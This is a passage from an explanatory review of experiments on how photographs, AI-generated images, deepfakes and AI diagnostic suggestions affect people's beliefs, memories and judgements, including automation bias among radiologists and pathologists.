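The next experiment tested whether the effect depends on trust in photographs. Half of 54 students saw photographs beside some of the names, and the other half saw short written descriptions of those photographs. The description of Key read "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". Photographs and descriptions raised belief by similar amounts (partial eta squared of 0.17 overall). With about 27 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between pictures and words. Still, a list of words lacks the causal connection to a scene that Walton thought set photographs apart, so trust in the camera cannot be the whole explanation.

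Finally, 70 students judged general-knowledge claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", which sometimes appeared with a picture of macadamia nuts. Photographs again raised belief in the claims (partial eta squared 0.09), mainly for hard ones, which people get right only about half the time. The students already leaned towards "true" without a photograph, and photographs increased that bias, which rules out the idea that photographs merely move people who lean towards "false" closer to an even split.

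### Ease or imagined evidence

One explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a claim. A photograph of macadamia nuts helps people picture the subject of a claim about them and quickly brings related ideas to mind. People tend to mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Other researchers have found that repeating a statement, making it rhyme or printing it in an easily readable colour also makes people more likely to believe it.

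The other explanation is that people treat the picture as slight evidence for the claim. Photographs usually record real events and are full of detail. People also expect a speaker, especially a researcher, to include only what is relevant, so they may assume the picture is there for a reason. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues asked a few pilot participants to think aloud. One accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

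Both explanations predict that a related photograph will raise belief, so most experiments cannot separate them. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, found a kind of claim for which the predictions differ. They asked 603 people online to judge price forecasts such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses". According to earlier work by Amos Tversky, people assess a comparison by thinking about the first item and then checking it against the second. A photograph of shrimp should therefore make the claim easier to process, and a photograph of roses should make it harder. If people instead treat photographs as evidence, either picture should raise belief.

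Some participants saw only familiar goods, and the rest saw obscure ones such as betel and leghorn. A second experiment, with 597 people, removed the labels that had named the goods in the photographs.

| Share of claims judged true | Photo of first item | No photo | Photo of second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure goods, experiment 1 | 61.5% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| Familiar goods, experiment 1 | 54.0% | 53.6% | 45.8% |
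| Obscure goods, experiment 2 | 58.0% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Familiar goods, experiment 2 | 53.8% | 52.3% | 47.0% |

A photograph of the first item raised belief when the goods were obscure, and a photograph of the second item lowered belief when the goods were familiar. This fits the fluency account well. Betel is hard to picture, so a photograph of it helps. People can already picture shrimp, so a photograph of shrimp adds little, but a photograph of roses interrupts them.

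Pictures of the second item made no reliable difference to belief when the goods were obscure, which favours fluency over the evidence account. A defender of the evidence account could explain both the rise and the fall in belief by saying that a photograph makes a product seem important, and so more likely to have risen in price. But a photograph should add most to the importance of a product that people barely know, so pictures of the second item should have lowered belief most for obscure goods. However, Zhang and colleagues inferred how easy the claims were to process from the position of the pictured item in the sentence, rather than measuring it. Price forecasts are also an unusual kind of claim, because nobody taking part could know the answer.

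Response times give the fluency account mixed support. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria in Canada, found that photographs affected judgments most when people decided quickly. It estimated that people who answered after two seconds judged 73% of claims true with a photograph and 67% without one, compared with 56% and 54% after ten seconds. But the claims that people answered relatively faster with a photograph were not the ones for which photographs raised belief most. Response time is a crude measure of ease here, since looking at a picture also takes time.

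King-Nyberg also found claims for which a photograph consistently lowered belief. One was that Alberto Fujimori was president of Peru, which is true. Fujimori's parents were Japanese immigrants, and some participants may have thought that the man in the picture did not look Peruvian. Another was that a sea urchin's mouth is on its top. The mouth is underneath, so a picture showing no mouth on top is evidence against the claim. People do sometimes inspect a photograph for evidence, and some of the photographs that researchers chose as nonprobative may have been probative. Fluency is the better explanation of the average effect, but it does not explain every item.

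### When photographs stop working

The effect also depends on what else people see. In a 2015 paper, Newman and colleagues added unrelated photographs, such as one of a trash can beside the macadamia claim, and varied the mix of conditions across eight experiments.

| What each participant saw | Effect of related photos | Effect of unrelated photos |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with related photos, unrelated photos and no photos | Belief rises | No change |
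| Claims with one kind of photo, mixed with claims without photos | Belief rises | Belief falls |
| Only related photos, only unrelated photos or no photos at all | No change | No change |

The last row shows the most serious limit on the truthiness effect. People who saw a related photograph with every claim believed the claims as often as people who saw no photographs. King-Nyberg suggests that this design may have been too weak to detect a small effect. However, the two experiments had 602 participants in total. Their pooled estimate was −0.02 on the scale of response bias, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.07, compared with an estimate of 0.17 in the experiments that mixed related photographs with bare claims. The two experiments would probably have detected an effect as large as 0.17, though they might have missed a much smaller one.

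Newman and colleagues think people notice how easy a claim feels only when they have harder claims to compare it with. They suggest people may instead pay attention to photographs as a cue only when some claims have them and others do not. Either way, a news feed in which some posts have pictures is closer to the conditions that produced the effect than an illustrated encyclopedia is.

The effect can last after the photograph is gone. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time*, Fenn, Newman and colleagues (2013) had people judge trivia claims, half of them with photographs, and then judge the same claims 48 hours later without any. People were still more likely to judge a claim true if it had first appeared with a photograph, and the effect was about as large as before. Some participants may have just repeated answers they remembered.

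King-Nyberg's main experiments avoid that problem, because people in one condition judged the claims only after the photographs were gone. In the first phase, they read 56 trivia claims, half with a related photograph. In most versions, they only reported what kind of picture, if any, came with each claim. After a short unrelated task, they saw the claims alone and judged them true or false. A comparison group judged each claim in a single phase, with any photograph in view. King-Nyberg expected a larger effect in the two-phase group, because people who can't see a photograph have less reason to suspect that it is swaying them.

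Six preregistered experiments gave that idea little support. When five of them were pooled, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations in the single-phase groups and 0.29 in the two-phase groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was significant in a more detailed model of all 81,424 judgements, but King-Nyberg considers it too small to be meaningful. Much of the difference came from five claims for which photographs lowered belief. Without those claims, the effects were 0.28 and 0.31.

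The remaining experiment found no reliable effect in either group. The two-phase group had seen the photographs without the claims, so a photograph may change belief in a claim only if the two are linked. The single-phase result is harder to explain because that group followed the usual procedure. King-Nyberg attributes it to chance and estimates that the experiment had less than a 70% probability of detecting an effect of the usual size.

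In the single-phase groups, a photograph raised the estimated probability of a "true" answer from 54% to 58%, or about one extra "true" in every 25 judgements. Repetition had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, people who had already read the claims in the first phase judged 73% of them true, compared with 56% for people reading them for the first time. Skitka's students followed 65% of the aid's false recommendations, but the comparison is limited because a photograph of macadamia nuts does not recommend an answer.

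### The brain images that failed to persuade

An effect this small could be due to chance and selective publication, as a related finding about brain scans turned out to be. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 undergraduates three invented news articles about brain research, each with faulty reasoning. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because it activates the temporal lobe, as doing mathematics does. Students rated the scientific reasoning higher when an article had a brain image than when it had a bar graph or no picture, though the image added no information to the text.

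In a second experiment, 128 students rated articles with brain images higher than articles with equally complex maps of brain activity, but the reported test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment used a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans. Among 108 students, those who saw a brain image agreed more with the conclusion that scans can serve as lie detectors. This was the largest of the three effects, at 0.40 standard deviations.

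Other scholars cited the finding widely, and some exaggerated it. In 2012 Newman and colleagues called it a "particularly worrisome example" of trust in pictures. Several members of the same group then tried to build on it and could not reproduce it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the third experiment ten times with 1,971 people. In four of the ten, average agreement was slightly lower with the brain image. When the new and original data were combined, a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study.

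Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain scan may influence readers no more than an ink blot if they cannot connect it to anything they know. That would fit the fluency account, since a picture people cannot interpret will not help them imagine a claim. They also replicated a separate finding that neuroscience language makes bad explanations more satisfying, with an effect of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The BBC article already contained such language, which may have persuaded readers before the picture could add anything.

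Comparison may matter for brain images too. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no bias in four experiments but did find one in a fifth, which let people compare brain images directly with other graphics. Truthiness similarly appears when people see a mix of claims with and without pictures. But comparison cannot fully explain the original result, because McCabe and Castel found their largest effect in the experiment where each person saw only one version of the article.

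The truthiness effect has a better record, having appeared repeatedly with different claims and in preregistered experiments with hundreds of participants. But much of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Stephen Lindsay, for example, co-wrote the 2012 paper and supervised King-Nyberg's thesis. King-Nyberg notes that nobody has done a formal meta-analysis, and that the typical published effect of about 0.20 standard deviations may be inflated because null results are less likely to be published.

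### AI-made images that seem to show the event

False news stories often come with pictures that appear to show the event in the headline. Guo, Zhong and Hu studied such pictures in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, November 2025). They wrote a false headline to match each of 20 photograph-like images made with the generator Midjourney, and added 20 true headlines with real photographs. The stories were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena, because views on politics or health might have outweighed the effect of the images.

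The 212 American participants first saw each image alone and rated how surprising it was and how real it looked. They then saw the headline and rated how much evidence the image provided for it. In a separate round, they rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

For false headlines, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence strength, holding the other ratings constant. An image that a participant rated 8 for realism would therefore be associated with about two points more belief than one rated 2. Surprise did not predict belief (coefficient −0.01).

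These are correlations, and the images may not have caused all of the differences in belief. The researchers did not randomly assign realistic and unrealistic images to the same headline, so an implausible scene could have made both the image look fake and the headline sound false, although the surprise ratings partly account for this. The evidence ratings are even more doubtful because participants gave them after reading the headline, and those who already believed it may have rated its image as stronger evidence. Because every headline had an image at this stage, the study cannot show whether the images raised belief at all.

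Next, participants learned which headlines were false. Their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and neither the images' rated realism nor their rated strength as evidence predicted how much belief remained. This is encouraging, but participants had been told to answer using what they had just learned, and they saw the headlines without the images. A week later, the image ratings also did not predict how well participants remembered the corrections.

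Another 150 people rated their belief without first examining the images. They believed the false headlines slightly more than the first group did, at 4.41 compared with 4.14, and the true ones about as much, so looking closely at an image may protect people a little. Guo and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The two groups were recruited separately, and the first group had also seen every headline once before rating its belief, which tends to raise belief in other experiments.

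This error differs from truthiness because the image can be relevant evidence. A picture of a thermometer is no reason to change your mind about thermometers, but a real photograph of a flood is good evidence that the flood happened. It was therefore sensible for participants to believe a headline more when its image looked real, but this misled them when a generated image made an invented scene look real. Every false headline in the study had a synthetic image and every true one had a real photograph, so anyone who could reliably tell the two apart could have sorted the headlines perfectly. On average, participants rated the true headlines at 4.81 and the false ones at 4.14.

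## Altered images, false memories and deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Altered pictures can affect what people remember of their own lives. In 2002 the psychologist Kimberley Wade and her colleagues showed adults a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon, a ride none of them had taken. The team interviewed each person three times and asked them to imagine the ride. By the end, half had a full or partial false memory of it.

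The photograph may have contributed less to the false memories than people usually assume. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) notes that Wade's team had no comparison group that only read about the ride. When Garry and Wade later compared photographs with written stories, the photographs were no better at planting memories, perhaps because people process a story more deeply. Imagining the ride over three interviews may also have helped create the memories.

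### Remembering the edited version

Wade's team had to doctor each photograph themselves, but phones now let anyone add or remove details in a few taps. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested how such edits affect memory. Its authors include Elizabeth Loftus, who pioneered research on false memories.

The researchers gave 200 American adults two minutes to look through 24 pictures, including politicians shaking hands, holiday views and a wedding. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes as a filler task and looked through a second set of 24. One group of 50 saw the same pictures again. Another saw the set after the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, made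 from the original pictures for one group and from the edited set for the other.

Everyone then answered a question about each original picture, such as whether they remembered a military presence in it. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Second set | False memories (out of 12) | Correct memories (out of 12) | Confidence in false memories |
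|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 2.3 (19%) | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Videos of original images | 2.8 (24%) | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Edited images | 3.8 (31%) | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited images | 4.6 (39%) | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Edited images produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as the originals, and videos of edited images about twice as many. The videos of edited images also raised people's confidence in their false memories by nearly a point on the seven-point scale. Animating the edited images reliably reduced correct memories, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not list the rise in false memories among their significant differences. The four groups did equally well on the 12 pictures that were never edited, so the edits probably caused the errors.

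One explanation is the source-monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson and her colleagues set out in 1993. In this framework, memories draw on experiences, conversations and pictures, and people can lose track of which detail came from where. But some participants may have had no memory to distort. They had about five seconds per picture, and someone who never noticed whether the original showed a military vehicle could only guess from the unreliable second version. The high confidence ratings suggest that not everyone was guessing, though people can be confident in a guess.

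In both cases, participants relied on pictures they had reason to doubt. The instructions told them they would see "filtered" versions, and the second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image". The label did not prevent false memories, though it may have reduced them. The experiment can't show whether it did, because every group saw the label. The word "enhanced" also suggests better colours more than it suggests an added army truck. People who were sceptical of the media and official information were not significantly less prone to false memories.

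### A confession flagged as fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used a much blunter label in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They filmed an actor playing John Carter, a fictional local official who appears to be secretly recorded while talking in a bar. He admits taking a bribe and, according to their transcript, adds that the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. The researchers made a deepfake of the scene by swapping in another actor's face. For a control version, they covered the incriminating words with slot machine noise.

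Some viewers first read a general warning that deepfake videos exist. Others read a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Both warnings came with a short explanation of the term "deepfake". Viewers then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". Someone who knows that a confession is fake should give about the same rating as someone who never heard it.

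The first experiment, with 175 people, compared viewers of the control version with viewers of the deepfake who had read the specific warning. The warned viewers gave an average rating of 0.87, while the control group gave −0.40. The warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office. The second experiment, with 275 people, added the real confession, the general warning and groups with no warning.

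| Warning | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video | Judged him guilty because of the deepfake | Judged him guilty because of the real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The control group averaged −0.29, and 10.4% of its members judged Carter guilty based on what they saw. The specific warning therefore removed more than half of the deepfake's effect, but not all of it.

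The general warning made people no more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, yet it lowered their guilt ratings about as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings for the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because they seem to make people doubt everything. When the researchers used a specific warning to falsely flag the real confession as a deepfake, many viewers believed it. A guilty politician who dismissed a real video as a deepfake would hope for the same response.

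The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that someone had seen her eating a burger. Viewers who had read the specific warning before the deepfake averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for unwarned viewers of the real version. The experiment had no control group, so we can't tell how many people would have believed the burger story without a confession.

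Some viewers did not believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said so. Their average guilt rating was still 0.87, and 54% of them relied on the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty. That share was 45% in the second experiment, which counted people who had read either warning, and 50% in the third.

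### Why a known fake still moves judgement

These viewers may not have been sure that the video was fake, since the group seems to include anyone who answered at least "maybe yes" when asked whether it was. Suppose a viewer is 70% sure that a confession is fake, would treat a real one as proof, and otherwise thinks guilt is as likely as not. The probability of guilt is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, so "maybe yes" is also a sensible answer when the viewer is asked whether the person is guilty.

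Doubt about the warning probably explains some of the effect, but it can't easily explain the result of the first experiment. If doubt were the only cause, people who accepted the warning should have given lower guilt ratings than people who did not. They did in the third experiment, where the published averages imply about 1.6 for warned viewers of the deepfake who did not accept the warning, compared with 0.67 for those who did. In the first experiment, both groups must have averaged about 0.87.

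Another reason is that people trust what they see in a video more than a warning label. Of those who concluded that the video was fake, most cited something in the video itself, such as visual defects, and only 20% to 43% mentioned the warning. Viewers who respond to a warning by inspecting the footage are still relying on the footage as evidence.

The most serious difficulty is that the setting was fictional. Carter does not exist, so there is no fact about whether he took a bribe, and participants had to judge him from a deepfake that was itself part of the fiction. People readily call a film character guilty even though they know an actor is playing the part. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some participants may have lost track of the difference between the fictional setting and the fake within it, although no one's written answers suggested this.

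*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, told participants about the crime separately from the video. They first read about a hit-and-run crash with an unknown driver. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver, while a control group saw no video. In both of the study's experiments, each with 1,250 people, viewers who had been warned about the deepfake thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did.

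The scoring in the first experiment probably exaggerated this difference. A written summary that did not mention Whittaker scored −3, while one that mentioned the accusation but called it unconfirmed scored 0. A careful reader who disbelieved the video could therefore score three points above someone who had never heard the accusation. The second experiment dropped the written summaries and found the same pattern, so the scoring can't be the main cause.

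In that experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Viewers who heard the second introduction gave lower guilt ratings. But even when they also got the warning, the deepfake influenced them about half as much as it influenced viewers who heard that she was a doctor and got no warning.

Spearing and colleagues explain this with a theory from research on corrected misinformation. People build a mental model of an event, and a correction that removes the culprit leaves a gap in it. The gap is uncomfortable, so they keep using the discredited information until they have a better explanation. The theory fits the crash, where somebody must have been driving, better than the bribe, because without the video Carter's viewers had no crime to explain. An experiment could test the theory by telling some warned viewers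 who the real driver was. If the theory is right, their suspicion of Whittaker should mostly disappear.

### How much video adds to text

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) found that people were better at telling real speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden from fabricated ones on video than in transcripts. This counts against the idea that moving pictures are especially convincing. In an experiment with 501 participants, who knew that half the speeches were fake, people judged 57% of transcripts correctly, 64% of silent videos, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

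Participants relied more on how a politician spoke than on what he said. A video adds a voice, a face and the match between them to the words in a transcript, and a forger may get any of the three wrong. Video's advantage over a transcript shrinks as forgeries improve. When the team later remade the fakes with the best software of 2023, people caught 83% of those with a voice actor's speech and 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

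Spotting a fake is a different task from resisting its influence, and participants who had just heard that half the clips were fake were unusually alert. Other researchers have compared how well text, audio and video mislead people who haven't been told to expect fakes. A first-year undergraduate with no special training used easily available online tools to make deepfakes of two Irish politicians in invented scandals for *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025). The researchers presented the scandals to 443 people as text, audio or video.

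*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the scandal after reading about it. The share rose to 14% with audio or an ordinary deepfake, and to 25% with a better deepfake from a paid service. The effects on voting intentions were less consistent. Stories about Simon Harris made people less willing to vote for him, and the audio version did so more than the paid deepfake. Stories about Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions in any format. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

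Most other comparisons also found that deepfakes misled people about as much as text did. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* describes an earlier study by Murphy's group. After seeing deepfaked clips, nearly half the participants "remembered" film remakes that do not exist, but written descriptions were just as effective. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, found deepfakes about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. *Beyond textual disinformation*, by Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), compared text, AI-generated stills and real videos with false context among 982 Americans. Video was more credible than text on the war in Ukraine, but not on the disappearance of flight MH370.

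Ching and colleagues found only 22 relevant studies up to April 2024, and many had no text version for comparison. The deepfakes in most of this research are also worse than those anyone can make in late 2026. Groh's participants did well on video because they could see and hear flaws, so a flawless fake might restore the advantage that people expect video to have.

### Damage that fact-checks leave behind

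Viewers who reject a deepfake may still think worse of the person in it. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians each one of four videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview in which she praised Christian values. The other three groups saw the interview with a false caption, a version with spliced audio, or a deepfake, all supporting the false claim that she favoured Christian refugees from Ukraine.

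Viewers rated the deepfake the least credible of the four, about one point below the real interview on a seven-point scale, but it still influenced them. The false belief that von der Leyen wanted to give Christian refugees preference averaged 4.01 after the deepfake and 3.47 after the real interview, and ratings of her integrity were about half a point lower after the deepfake. The spliced video raised the false belief at least as much without reliably harming her image. The effect did not extend to three other false statements about the EU and refugees. Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that the videos worked by seeming credible.

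In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and his colleagues asked whether a correction undoes such harm. In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times over about a week. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an anti-immigrant speech. Some participants read tips on spotting false news beforehand, and others read a point-by-point fact-check straight afterwards.

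*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people in both countries found the fakes much less believable than genuine videos but still lowered their opinion of the politician. Supporters lowered theirs most, since opponents already had a low opinion. The fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but didn't restore the politicians' reputations, and the tips had almost no effect. The harm had mostly faded by the end of the week, though a second viewing increased it among Americans.

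These results are group averages, so they don't prove that the people who rejected a video were the ones whose opinion fell. A minority who believed it could have pulled the average down. Clark and Lewandowsky avoided that problem by separately analyzing viewers who accepted the warning, but their study used an invented official. None of these studies has yet shown the effect in individual viewers for a real politician. The evidence on fact-checks also conflicts. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports experiments in which journalists' fact-checks did reduce the harm.

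If the effect is real, it may occur because correcting a belief does not always change an attitude. After a fact-check, people know that Pelosi never said the words, but they have still had the unpleasant experience of watching her seem to say them, and that feeling may affect their answer when they are asked how much they like her. Participants' views of the Capitol riot itself did not change, which is more consistent with a reaction to Pelosi than to the message.

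### What a disclosure label can do

The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. This relies on viewers discounting an image once they know it is fake. The experiments suggest that a label mainly helps viewers know that an image is fake, and that the image can still influence them afterwards.

Even that step is unreliable. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 40% of viewers who read that the video was a deepfake did not later say that it was one. They read this explicit warning just before watching, and Spearing's participants saw theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds. A small tag in the corner of a social media post will probably be less effective than either warning.

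Discounting a known fake is harder. Such a fake is no better evidence than a nonprobative photograph, so viewers should go back to the belief they would hold without it. But people who first learn of John Carter from his confession have no earlier opinion to go back to. Participants in the memory experiment had an original picture to recall, but they learned from the label only that AI had enhanced the second picture, not which details to ignore.

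A more useful label would give the viewer what they need for that step. It could show the original of an edited photograph or mark the changes, and it could correct a false accusation by stating what actually happened, if known. Spearing and colleagues also suggest explaining how someone detected the fake or why its maker produced it, though they did not test this. Clark and Lewandowsky argue that platforms should consider removing harmful deepfakes. That would spare later viewers both steps, but removing a real confession by mistake would destroy good evidence, so a platform would need to be surer that a video is fake to remove it than to label it.

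## Radiologists and doctors who follow a machine's wrong reading

A radiologist who uses AI has to look at the evidence, whereas students in the flight simulator could go wrong by never looking at the gauges. The software marks a suspicious area or proposes a grade, and the radiologist, who is trained to read the image, sees it on the same screen. If people followed machines only because they failed to look at anything else, wrong advice should do little harm here.

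### Planted errors on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to each read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. The category largely determines what happens to the patient next, though it is not a diagnosis.

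The software proposed a category and could show a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. Its suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the readers a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
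| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the software's suggestion was right, and experience helped only when it was wrong. Even then, the very experienced readers chose the correct category less than half the time. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the software suggested too high a category, inexperienced readers were the most biased, with an average score of 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other two groups.

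The readers disagreed with about a fifth of the machine's correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying it. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 test mammograms. Based on the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% and the very experienced on about 71%.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about everyday practice. The main gap is that nobody read the mammograms without the supposed AI, which the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 may have been hard enough that readers would have got them wrong anyway. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a reader's wrong answer was not necessarily the same as the machine's.

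In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. He concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in routine screening. He also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Some of the apparent trust in machines may therefore be a general tendency to trust advice.

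### Agreement and influence

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, with four weeks between the two readings. Their accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it.

The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI, so the high percentage is less troubling than the similar mammography results. Pathologists who were right alone adopted the AI's error in only 12 readings (0.2% of the total). In 477 readings, a pathologist who was wrong alone was right with the AI.

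The 0.2% understates the danger of wrong advice, because the AI was rarely wrong, and when it was, the pathologists were usually wrong without it too. The published counts imply that pathologists working alone were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings where the AI erred. In at least 31% of the readings they got right alone, they were wrong when they had the AI's wrong advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that earlier studies had found in other medical fields.

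An estimate on a scale also lets researchers measure partial influence, usually as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight runs from 0, when the advice is ignored, to 1, when it is adopted fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the pathologist's first one did.

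Averaging two independent estimates is sensible if they are equally good, so giving advice a weight of a half isn't overtrust in itself. It becomes overtrust when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. Pathologists with a time limit did not adopt wrong advice more often, but they relied on the AI more, and the errors they adopted moved their estimates further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

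All of these figures also depend on someone knowing the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély had 51 Hungarian school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without an AI that the researchers had chosen for its mistakes. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and called 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

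The AI had learned from the same database, so it had probably learned some of the database's mistakes. Students gained a point for accepting such a mistake and lost one for seeing the disease. But the panel was not clearly better than the database, since the panelists often disagreed about the exact grade before they conferred. Many medical images have no undisputed reading, so researchers can't say whether a person who agreed with the machine about one of them trusted it too much.

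### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

The wrong suggestions in the 2023 mammography experiment mostly tested for commission errors, in which the reader follows wrong advice. A missed cancer is usually an omission error, because the software doesn't mark the cancer and the reader doesn't notice it.

For *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers had deliberately included 28 of the product's real mistakes. It had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases and marked something harmless in the other 14.

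| Type of case | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | Readers' median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI flagged | Readers' median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The first row is what automation bias predicts, and this time there is a reading without AI for comparison. In the second row, readers cleared more healthy women with AI than they had alone, although automation bias predicts that false marks would persuade them to see cancer. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when they read it alone, but only two did with AI, even though the AI had placed three marks on it.

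Those three marks carried suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, so readers may have taken them as reassurance. Readers also called fewer images suspicious in both kinds of case, as would happen if they had raised their threshold. They may have come to expect a strong mark wherever there was a cancer, and dismissed anything without one. Everyone did the AI round second, so having seen the cases before could explain some of the change.

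In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece, the Milan breast radiologist Pesapane argues from the eye-tracking data that readers missed the cancers because they searched less when the software showed nothing. But they fixated on only slightly fewer points, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it, which would be closer to deferring to the machine than to failing to check it.

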